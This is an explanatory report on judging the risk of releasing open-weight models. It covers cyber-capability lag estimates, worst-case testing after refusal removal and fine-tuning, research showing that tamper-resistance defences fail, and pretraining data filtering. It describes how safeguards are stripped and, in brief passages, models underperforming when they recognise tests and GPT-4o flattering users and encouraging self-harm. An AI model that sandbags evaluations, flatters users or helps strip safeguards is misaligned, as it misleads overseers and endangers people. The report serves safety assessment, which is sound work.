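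Closed models are the hardest to place in this comparison. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that they are safe, because people do get past their safeguards. But an assessor who ignores the safeguards makes the opposite mistake of treating everything a closed model can do as already available to criminals. Safeguards can make a large difference. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but never got past those of the Claude models they tried. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, so an independent replication would be valuable.

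The last row accounts for timing. If criminals who now misuse closed models make 1,000 attempts a month, the release adds 30 successes a month, or 120 over the four months until an equally capable model appears, and none after that. That the added harm is temporary is a legitimate argument for release, but it relies on a forecast that could be wrong. If two developers each plan to release because they expect the other to, neither has shown that the models would have come out anyway.

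### How far open models trail closed ones

To use that row, an assessor needs to know how long open models take to match closed ones. Defenders can use the same figure to estimate how long they have to prepare.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a study of this gap in cyberattack skills, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute tested two open-weight models from Chinese companies, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. For each, it looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two release dates.

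The first part used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen were suited to a technical person with little security experience, 25 to someone with one to three years, 19 to someone with three to ten, and 8 to someone with more than ten. The models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

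The second part used simulated company networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack without help. In one of them, "The Last Ones", the attack has 32 steps and runs through about 20 computers. UK AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest models for cyberattacks.

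UK AISI summarises the lag as 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 well but understates DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on the long attack, which must have been more than seven months.

The open models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. In the other pair, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but UK AISI ran the open models elsewhere, so real costs may differ. Still, a criminal with thousands of possible targets might well prefer the cheaper model even though it is half a year behind,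 and measuring the lag only in months does not account for this difference in cost.

UK AISI did not tune its setup to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It tested them on only a few simulated networks, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. When a model stalled, the testers couldn't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long task. The results don't apply to other dangers, such as biological ones. They also don't predict how soon open models will make the same jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

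The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US counterpart of UK AISI, tested GLM-5.2 in the same month. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts its cyber skills level with Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months, and its overall ability level with GPT-5.2, a lag of about six. The gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview depended heavily on the test. GLM-5.2 scored 91% to Mythos Preview's 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but 21% to 57% on ExploitBench, where a model receives a known vulnerability in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and builds the most powerful attack it can.

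A few weeks later the two institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, just before its weights were due to be released. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model looks weak or strong depending on which models it is compared with. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The American models achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached step 28.5.

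But GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model for such work, had scored 24% on ExploitBench and reached step 11. Kimi K3 also completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already completed it in earlier tests. So an assessor comparing Kimi K3 with existing open models would have found a clear increase in the capabilities attackers could download.

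The comparison with American models also needs care because the testers switched off the safeguards those models have in public use, so as to measure their full ability. Criminals can't get the models in that form. "Well behind US rivals" is a fair description of Kimi K3's skill, but it is little help in judging marginal risk, especially as Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it attempting any of the attacks.

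Other estimates use different methods. The research group Epoch AI, whose findings are collected in *Open-weight models*, combines many tests into one index of general ability, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe a cybersecurity-only version in *The Epoch Brief*. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds the date when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on another general index. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 tests, separates tests with public questions from those with secret ones. The news site The Decoder reports work by Lyptus Research on 291 hacking tasks, rated by how long they would take a person.

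| Estimate | What it measures | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| The Decoder on Lyptus Research, 2026 | Cyber | 5.7 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 only | About 4 months on cyber, 6 overall |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
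| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon's Ergo |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 mixed tests | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |

The estimates differ even in the direction of change. Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap grew slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, while UK AISI's estimate of the cyber gap shrank.

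Part of the explanation is that a model can be strong in one field and weak in another. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November 2026, Raschka's method put it 64 days behind in general ability. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) matches its cyber performance on three new simulated networks with that of a closed model from June, a lag of about five months. Kimi K3 showed a similar pattern, and The Decoder suggests this may be because Moonshot trained it mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge and programming. A US official has accused the company of copying this way, but the link to the cyber scores is a guess.

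Public tests also tend to make open models look closer to closed models than they are, perhaps because developers train on material similar to the tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test that CAISI wrote.

The measured gap also depends on how much effort testers put in. According to The Decoder, when Lyptus Research let GPT-5.3-Codex use ten million tokens instead of two million, it could handle tasks that take a person 10.5 hours, up from 3.1 hours. Two laboratories that set different token limits could easily report different gaps.

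The lag also depends on the date from which people count. Raschka's figure of 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro had grown to 93 by December 3, because the model's lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. He also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Some estimates rest on little data. Mantell and Stewart report that GLM-5.3 scores 160 on Epoch's cyber index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), but they caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

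For an actual release, an assessor should treat the estimate for the skill that makes the model dangerous as a range. For a model that is good at hacking, 4 to 7 months is a reasonable starting point in late 2026. General rankings give a rougher check. Ergo, whose weights Amazon released on December 1, scored 323 on Raschka's index, and anyone could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Unless Ergo has an unusual dangerous skill, its release probably gave attackers little they couldn't get before.

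A steady lag can still be a problem. UK AISI's December results suggest that the lag has stayed roughly constant while the attacks that open models can carry out have become more serious. If a hospital needs a year to replace its vulnerable software, even a reliable five-month warning is too short.

### A baseline that rises with every release

The main objection to using marginal risk is the OECD's "boiling frog" problem, in which each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose criminals carry out 100 successful attacks a year, and ten developers in turn release models that each raise that number by 8%, an increase every developer considers acceptable. The number of successful attacks rises to 216 a year (100 × 1.08¹⁰).

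The constant percentage also hides growing harm. The first release adds 8 attacks a year, and the tenth adds 16 because it starts from 200, but both are assessed as an 8% increase.

Defenders of the marginal test have a good reply. If the tenth developer keeps its weights private, criminals will use the ninth model and carry out 200 attacks instead of 216. If another model already does everything the tenth one does, refusing to release it prevents no attacks, and honest users lose whatever is better about it. Blaming one developer for the whole rise from 100 to 216 attacks would be a mistake, and basing the decision on that rise would block releases for very little gain in safety.

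But the reply depends on the existing models being equivalent. A model that adds 8% is not equivalent to the one before it, and the total doubled because ten "nearly equivalent" models were released. Each of the ten developers could also have correctly given the same reply. There is no point at which somebody looks at the total. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their framework, which can show where developers and other companies need to coordinate but can't make them do it.

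The remedy is to keep the marginal test and add a second review of cumulative risk against a fixed reference point, such as the tools available on a chosen date. For example, reviewers could agree in advance to look again once successful attacks have risen 50% above that point. If attacks start at 100 and each release adds 8% to the current total, five releases bring the total to 147 and a sixth brings it to 159, so the sixth triggers the review even though it adds the same 8% as the others.

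The review can lead to measures other than a refusal. Blocking only the sixth model would prevent 12 of the extra attacks a year and leave the other 47. Faster security updates, or an agreement that covers the next several releases from every developer, might prevent far more. No single developer can arrange most of these measures, so a public body is probably better placed to maintain the reference point and call the review.

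The total must also include the effect of defences. If defenders use the same ten models to repair their software, and by the end they stop half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the figure is 108 instead of 216. An assessor who held both the defences and the reference point fixed would mistake a small increase for a crisis. Open-weight models are convenient reference points because testers can keep running them on new tests.

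## Testing what the model can do after others modify it

Comparing a release with a baseline also requires estimating how much the new model would help attackers, which is easy to get wrong. In the example of the small company's network, the developer expected criminals to succeed in 24 of 100 attempts with its model, and in 21 with the closed models they could already misuse. Suppose the developer arrived at 24 by testing the model exactly as it planned to post it. If someone removes the model's refusals after the release, connects it to hacking software and succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts, the release has added 9 successes instead of the 3 the developer estimated.

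### Why the released version gives only a lower bound

Developers often test safety by sending a finished model harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. As Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, this measures only the released version, and a determined attacker may train the model further. In their study of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the released model scored about 0% on long questions about creating a biological threat because it refused to answer, so the score didn't measure what it knew. A version that OpenAI had trained to answer, and trained further in biology, beat the human experts' score of roughly 20%.

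Removing a model's refusals lets an attacker use what the model can already do, and extra training, tools or computing time can make it more capable. Refusals alone offer little protection. Researchers defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested, according to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026).

Testing a model as released gives only a lower bound on the capability a particular attacker could get from it. The attacker will choose the most capable version they can make. That version is at least as capable as the released model, because the attacker can always leave the model unchanged, and it may be far more capable. Worst-case testing means measuring what a model can do after a capable adversary has modified it. This also gives a lower bound, since testers try only a few of the versions an attacker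 could make, but normally a much closer one.

M has to be limited to what a realistic adversary could do. With unlimited money and time, an attacker could train a new model from scratch, so the maximum would be the same regardless of what the developer released.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes David Krueger, a machine learning professor who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Strictly speaking, he is right, because someone may later find a modification that makes the model dangerous. But if a serious attempt to find one fails, that is still some evidence of safety, and its strength depends on who tried and what resources they had.

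### Who might modify the model

The same taxonomy describes adversaries by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each has four or five levels, which makes 12,500 combinations. Grouping adversaries roughly by skill, data and spending is enough for planning tests.

| Adversary | Skill with AI | Data | Budget | A matching test |
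|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual user | Writes prompts | Public material | Under $1,000 | Ordinary prompts to a copy that someone else has modified |
| Capable small group | Runs the model and builds tools around it | Public datasets | $1,000 to $1 million | A version without refusals, with a browser and other tools |
| Expert team | Retrains the weights | Specialist data it collects, or gets through a university or company | $1 million to $10 million | Fine-tuning on specialist data, with tools |
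| State or similar body | Invents new methods | Its own laboratories and archives | Over $10 million | Often none, because it may be able to train its own model |

The taxonomy's evidence on past attacks suggests that expert teams with large budgets are rare. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars. However, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme, so well-funded attackers can't be ruled out. Attackers may also have plenty of time. Among 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates, half involved more than about three months of planning, so a test that gives someone one afternoon with the model may miss much of what an attacker could do with it.

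Real people don't fit neatly into these classes. One of the taxonomy's examples is a radicalised microbiology graduate who has a university laboratory and several months, but less than $1,000 and little experience with AI. This person already knows most of what a biology quiz covers, so a better test would measure how much the model helps a trained biologist plan the work.

Developers often leave their imagined attacker vague. Some of the 12 published safety policies surveyed in the taxonomy describe the attacker in fairly specific terms. The company Magic, for example, imagines a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others mention "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" attackers without defining them, and several describe no attacker at all. Major developers of open-weight models, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly published no such descriptions.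 If a developer reports that its model gives little help to "low-skilled actors", readers need to know whether those actors could download a modified copy.

People who lack the skill to remove a model's safeguards can often still use a modified copy, because only one person has to do the skilled work. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that a single modification can give many users a model with weakened safeguards. A speaker in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* said in 2025 that a simple search of Hugging Face turned up some 7,000 models tuned to have no safeguards. A pilot test described in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* found almost no guardrails in such copies. If an expert team spends $1 million on a modification and 10,000 people download the result, the cost is $100 per user.

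Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the developer Z.ai, think well-resourced attackers pose most of the risk from the largest models, because running and fine-tuning these models takes a lot of computing power and expertise. This is plausible when attackers run the model themselves, but less so if an outside company hosts the modified copy.

People who remove a model's refusals often publish the result, while a group that had trained a model for a weapons programme would probably keep it secret. A tester should therefore assume that casual users have a copy without refusals, but not necessarily the most dangerous version anyone could make. But a biology company might greatly improve a model's laboratory skills and publish the new weights for other researchers, giving attackers a version they couldn't have made themselves.

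### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI published the first detailed example of worst-case testing before a release, a study by Wallace and colleagues. They wanted to know how capable gpt-oss-120b could become if attackers modified it, whether this went beyond what people could already get, and how easily an outsider could achieve it. They covered biology and cybersecurity but left out a third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI that improves itself, because they thought the model was far from a worrying level and that a little more training wouldn't change this.

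OpenAI imagined the attacker as an expert team that could collect specialist data and spend $1 million or more on computing. The team could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build an equally good model from scratch. OpenAI simulated this attack using its own best training methods. It first made a version that almost never refused requests, with no loss of general ability. It then trained one version for biology, using specialist material and a web browser, and another for hacking, using 264 puzzles and a computer terminal.

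Under OpenAI's policy on severe risks, a model reaches the High level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below High, so a modified gpt-oss that performed no better than o3 should be below High too. The comparisons with other open-weight models tested whether the release would add anything to what attackers could already download.

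| Biology test | What it measures | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Hands-on know-how, in multiple-choice questions | 1 point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
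| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining failures in experiments whose instructions aren't online | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, averaged | Work with pathogens, molecular biology and virology | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |

The modified model answered written questions very well but remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions, even after training aimed at that skill.

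Extra training had a much smaller effect on hacking. It raised the score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss did as badly as o3 or worse. No model succeeded in any of the five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues suggest several reasons. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser helped in only 4% of attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, which a small amount of hacking training did not fix.

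They also estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching public code for flaws at home could perhaps make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed inside a company's network probably couldn't.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing what was already available, and said the results contributed to its decision to release the model. The study wasn't meant to settle that decision; OpenAI also considers threat models and safeguards.

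The comparison with open models probably overstated the marginal risk, because OpenAI modified its own model but not its competitors'. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the competitors' worst-case abilities must be higher than the reported scores. When they compared the released gpt-oss, without a browser, with the other open-weight models, another model already matched or nearly matched it on most of the biology tests.

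The comparison with o3 could mislead in the other direction. For biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals, which the public never had, to represent what attackers might get by evading o3's safeguards. Comparing gpt-oss with that version is a fair way to judge whether gpt-oss reached High, but it understates the marginal risk if o3's safeguards stopped anyone. Scoring below o3 also left little room for error, because OpenAI was already treating another closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

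The method has held up better than the cybersecurity findings, which are now out of date. Within a year, Kimi K3 could sometimes complete an entire simulated network attack.

### METR's review of the method

OpenAI had outsiders review its plans before it ran the tests on gpt-oss. One of them was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR received an early draft of the study, a description of the training data, and results and transcripts from a trial of the method on another model, o4-mini.

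The review was narrow. OpenAI accepted suggestions for further tests or better elicitation (the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance), but the suggestions had to concern catastrophic risks and be feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. It also did not consider better-funded attackers than the one OpenAI had imagined, such as a biology start-up that retrained the model and published the result.

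METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR's table shows eight. The review improved the study by leading OpenAI to fix a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance and to add training data closer to that test. These changes were important because ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts. However, OpenAI followed only two of METR's six suggestions for additional tests.

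One of METR's urgent requests was for clear criteria for calling a model High, and METR considers it only partly met. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. This is a serious gap because outsiders can examine the scores but can't check whether they justify the conclusion that the model is below High, or whether the thresholds have changed.

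METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its public account. METR says its conclusions didn't change, but that it removed, at OpenAI's request, one reference to differences between the draft and the published study. So the review is good evidence about the elicitation methods but much weaker evidence about the release as a whole.

### How many developers test this way

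According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

A RAND review published in May 2026 covers more models. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers inherited their testing practices from closed models and so miss risks particular to published weights. They call testing that accounts for those risks "proportional evaluation". They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 against four such approaches, labelled PE1 to PE4. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

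Failing to meet the four approaches means that an assessor can rarely take a worst-case figure from the developer's own report. The same is true of the baseline, so an assessor who wants to compare a modified new model with modified existing ones will usually have to pay for both sets of tests. The failure doesn't make a model dangerous, as some families may have no worrying skills. A count of families also gives a minor model as much weight as a leading one.

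A later release shows that smaller projects can do part of this. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how the developers of Apertus, a Swiss project, tested their multimodal model before publishing it. For every scenario with a malicious user, including weapons, disinformation and child sexual abuse, they tested both the intended release and copies with the refusals removed. They also gave early access to a security company for hacking tests, to a defence ministry research centre for an overall risk evaluation, and to Spiez Lab, a Swiss government laboratory, for tests on chemical, biological and similar weapons. The safety lead's recommendation then informed the release decision.

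Testing a copy of the model that no longer refuses requests costs far less than simulating what an expert team could do with a million-dollar budget, so it is a sensible first step. If this copy is clearly weaker than existing open-weight models, more expensive tests are unlikely to change the decision. If it is about as good as they are, or close to a dangerous level, the developer should test what specialist data and tools would add.

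### How these tests can mislead

Weak elicitation is the most likely reason for a low score. Testers may use too little training, try only one method, or stop the model before it finishes. *Open Technical Problems* notes that results depend heavily on the training settings and data, and that safeguards that withstand some modifications fail against others. A report should therefore give the number of methods, the number of attempts and the amount of computing power used, and show how the score changed as effort increased. If the score was still rising when testing stopped, the testers did not find the model's maximum score. OpenAI plotted such curves and found that letting many copies of the model vote on an answer brought no improvement.

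Scores can also rise after release, as people find better methods to apply to the same weights. Suppose a developer treats 60% on a test as dangerous, and its modified model scores 52%. If earlier models gained 10 points in the year after their release, the developer should expect this one to reach 62%. Tse and colleagues recommend setting more cautious warning levels for open-weight models than for closed ones because the developer can't add controls once the weights are released.

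A related mistake is to confuse refusal with inability. A model may score zero because it refuses a task or because it can't do it, and readers can't tell which from the final score alone. METR therefore asked OpenAI for refusal rates before and after fine-tuning.

Missing tools can make a capable model look weak. A model that can search the web or run code may do far better than one answering from memory, and OpenAI considered browsing one of the main reasons its biology version improved. Its tests still used fairly basic tools. Wallace and colleagues say an attacker might do better with specialised hacking software or programs that divide work among several copies of a model. They did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. A reader should look for a list of tools and check that all the models compared had the same ones.

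Some models recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, possibly performing below their ability. Fine-tuning for high scores probably reduces this problem, since it rewards the model for doing its best, but may not eliminate it. Signs of the problem in a test report include transcripts in which the model writes that it is being tested, and a large jump in score after brief training that taught it little new. If the testers don't report whether anyone read the transcripts, they may not have checked for such remarks.

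Benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, can also be poor measures of actual harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes how training on similar questions inflates scores, and how some tests on genetic sequences contain shortcuts, such as the length of the sequence, that let a model answer correctly without using any biology. TroubleshootingBench reduces the risk of inflated scores by using instructions that experts had followed in their own laboratories and that aren't online. But explaining on paper why an experiment failed is different from carrying one out. A report that bases a claim about weapons on benchmark scores alone, without a human comparison or a check for leaked questions, leaves out most of the support the claim needs.

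Trials with people can measure how much models help them, not just the models' performance on their own. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices who could use several leading AI models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with only internet search. The tasks still tested knowledge, however, and not laboratory work.

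Tests that are too small or set at the wrong difficulty can hide real differences. The TroubleshootingBench set used to compare models with experts has 52 questions, so a model that answers half of them correctly has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. With a test this small, evaluators may find "no significant difference" even when the difference is fairly large. The tasks in OpenAI's simulated networks were too hard, and when every model scores zero, evaluators can't tell which is more dangerous or how close any came to succeeding.

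## Which safeguards still work after release

Worst-case tests estimate what attackers could do with a modified model. How many attackers succeed depends partly on which safeguards still work after release. To identify those safeguards, an assessor can ask who has to act for each one to keep working.

| Who has to act | Safeguards | After release |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Monitoring, account bans, filters on its servers, recall | Stop working for every downloaded copy |
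| Users and hosting companies | Filters shipped with the weights, licences, watermarks, moderation of sharing sites | Work where people cooperate |
| Nobody | Refusals, suppressed knowledge, knowledge the model never learned | Work until someone changes the model or supplies what it lacks |

### Safeguards that need the developer

Monitoring, account bans and server-side filters work only on requests that pass through the developer's servers, so an assessor should not count them as safeguards for downloaded copies. Rules about who may use a model should not count either, because, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) explains, they can't apply to weights that anyone can get.

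A developer can recall a model only while it holds all the copies. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It could not have recalled gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

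### Why refusals come off so easily

A model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. Refusal training comes later and is much shorter. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over what a model can already do. After refusal training, the pharmacists' assistant retains the lethal dose of a heart drug but has learned when to withhold it. A little more training can change that behavior.

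*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models' refusals survive modification. It is the study behind the University of Waterloo's report that researchers had defeated the safeguards of 21 models. The team tried nine kinds of modification, including two that used only harmless training data, and searched for the most damaging settings of each. They scored each modified model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. They also required it to keep at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because an incoherent model is of little use to a criminal.

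All 21 models reached scores above 0.74 under at least one modification, including five versions of a Llama model that researchers had trained to resist tampering. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but early tests on two larger ones showed no sign that larger models are more resistant. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93 under an attack that brought its 8-billion-parameter counterpart to 0.83.

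Harmless training also raised the scores, though by less, so a hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model should test its refusals again.

Training models to resist tampering helped against weak attacks. When harmful examples made up only 2% of a short training run, a carefully tuned defence called Booster cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. It made almost no difference against a full-strength attack. A defence like this could still be worth including if it doesn't damage the model, because it may prevent some accidents.

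### Why claims of durable safeguards were too strong

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, a method that simulates attacks during training to teach the model to withstand them. The paper described TAR as the first method to prove robust under its rigorous tests. The researchers tried 28 simulated attackers and reported resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights.

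*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) then re-examined TAR and another defence, RepNoise, which tries to scramble a model's internal processing of harmful requests. It used only the kinds of attack that the inventors had said their defences could resist, but small changes to the tests made both defences fail. For example, the original RepNoise test had excluded chance variation between training runs, and some attacks succeeded once the new tests allowed for it.

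TAR also worsened the model's general performance, which a test of harmfulness alone would not measure. Hossain and colleagues found that a TAR-trained Llama model scored about 18% on the general knowledge test before anyone attacked it, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. Part of the loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

An attacker who keeps training can make a defended model more harmful. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defences to four open-weight models and continued the same attack for three passes through the attack's training data. They repeated this at three learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment, for a total of 72 runs. In every run, the model ended up more harmful than it had been at release, by an average of 0.37 on a 0-to-1 scale. At the highest learning rate, all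 six defended versions of Llama-3.1 finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

One defence, VAA, kept the Zephyr model below 0.07 throughout. But the defended Zephyr started with a capability score of 0.43, against 0.66 for the ordinary version. The team ran each combination only once and can't say whether VAA would survive a longer attack.

These failures all occur because the defender has to guess what an attacker will do and build defences against it into the weights before release, while the attacker can study the released weights and then choose a method and a budget. Zloczower and colleagues surveyed 15 defences and found that each represented the attacker in a limited way, such as by simulating a short attack.

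Showing that a model's safeguards resist 1,000 retraining steps does not show that they would resist 10,000. *Open Technical Problems* notes that inventors of safeguards often report resistance to thousands of steps or more, whereas independent testers have found resistance to at most several hundred. Zloczower and colleagues recommend measuring a model's harmfulness and ability throughout an attack, and running the same attack on an undefended model for comparison. *TamperTest* (2026), a testing framework, measures harmfulness and ability throughout retraining.

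### Leaving the knowledge out

If a model never learned how to do something dangerous, removing its refusals will not reveal it. An attacker has to find the missing information and teach it to the model. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in August 2025, in a project by EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They used fairly harmless weapons-related biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

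They filtered the training data in two stages:

1. A program looked in each document for words from a list of suspicious terms, which a language model had drawn up from 24,453 biology papers. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data.
2. A small AI classifier read the rest and rejected those that seemed to contain the unwanted knowledge. The team had trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents, so that it could tell them apart from ordinary biology.

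This filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed the 8.4% of pretraining documents that the word list flagged.

The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One used the unfiltered data and the others used filtered versions. The team measured the unwanted knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on this set, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second test that hid the other options, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

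The filtered models then resisted relearning the missing biology through up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Training on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after training that suppresses knowledge by disrupting the model's internal processing of it.

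The team saw no loss in unrelated abilities, such as general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. They caution that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests don't detect. The removal would also limit some products more than others. For example, an assistant for pharmacists trained without text about poisons would be safer but would do its job poorly.

Filtering failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking stopped this in the released version, but no defence worked when the researchers combined further training with text supplied in the prompt.

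This weakness matters because many products now let a model search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can search for a document could also read it without the model, so the model may add little. That argument is reasonable for a single fact but weaker for a long project, where a model could find, compare and explain hundreds of papers.

The team also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping to protect them further. This didn't clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the unwanted knowledge.

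The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates the cost at about $200. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little. They think good documents would be the larger obstacle, because the dataset they used, together with its tests, cost its makers more than $200,000. Nobody has yet measured how good an attacker's documents would need to be.

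The public announcement went further than this evidence. In the University of Oxford (2025) press release, Stephen Casper, one of the two lead authors, said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The study calls 10,000 steps "not a very large amount" and says that other attacks would probably work better.

### What later work has changed

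Later researchers have mostly built on the result. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) calls careful filtering of whole documents highly effective at suppressing weapons-related knowledge, and reports that most leading laboratories do some basic filtering. But basic filtering can be quite different from what O'Brien and colleagues did. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content from a model's training data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. An assessor should therefore ask a developer what it removed and how it checked the effect.

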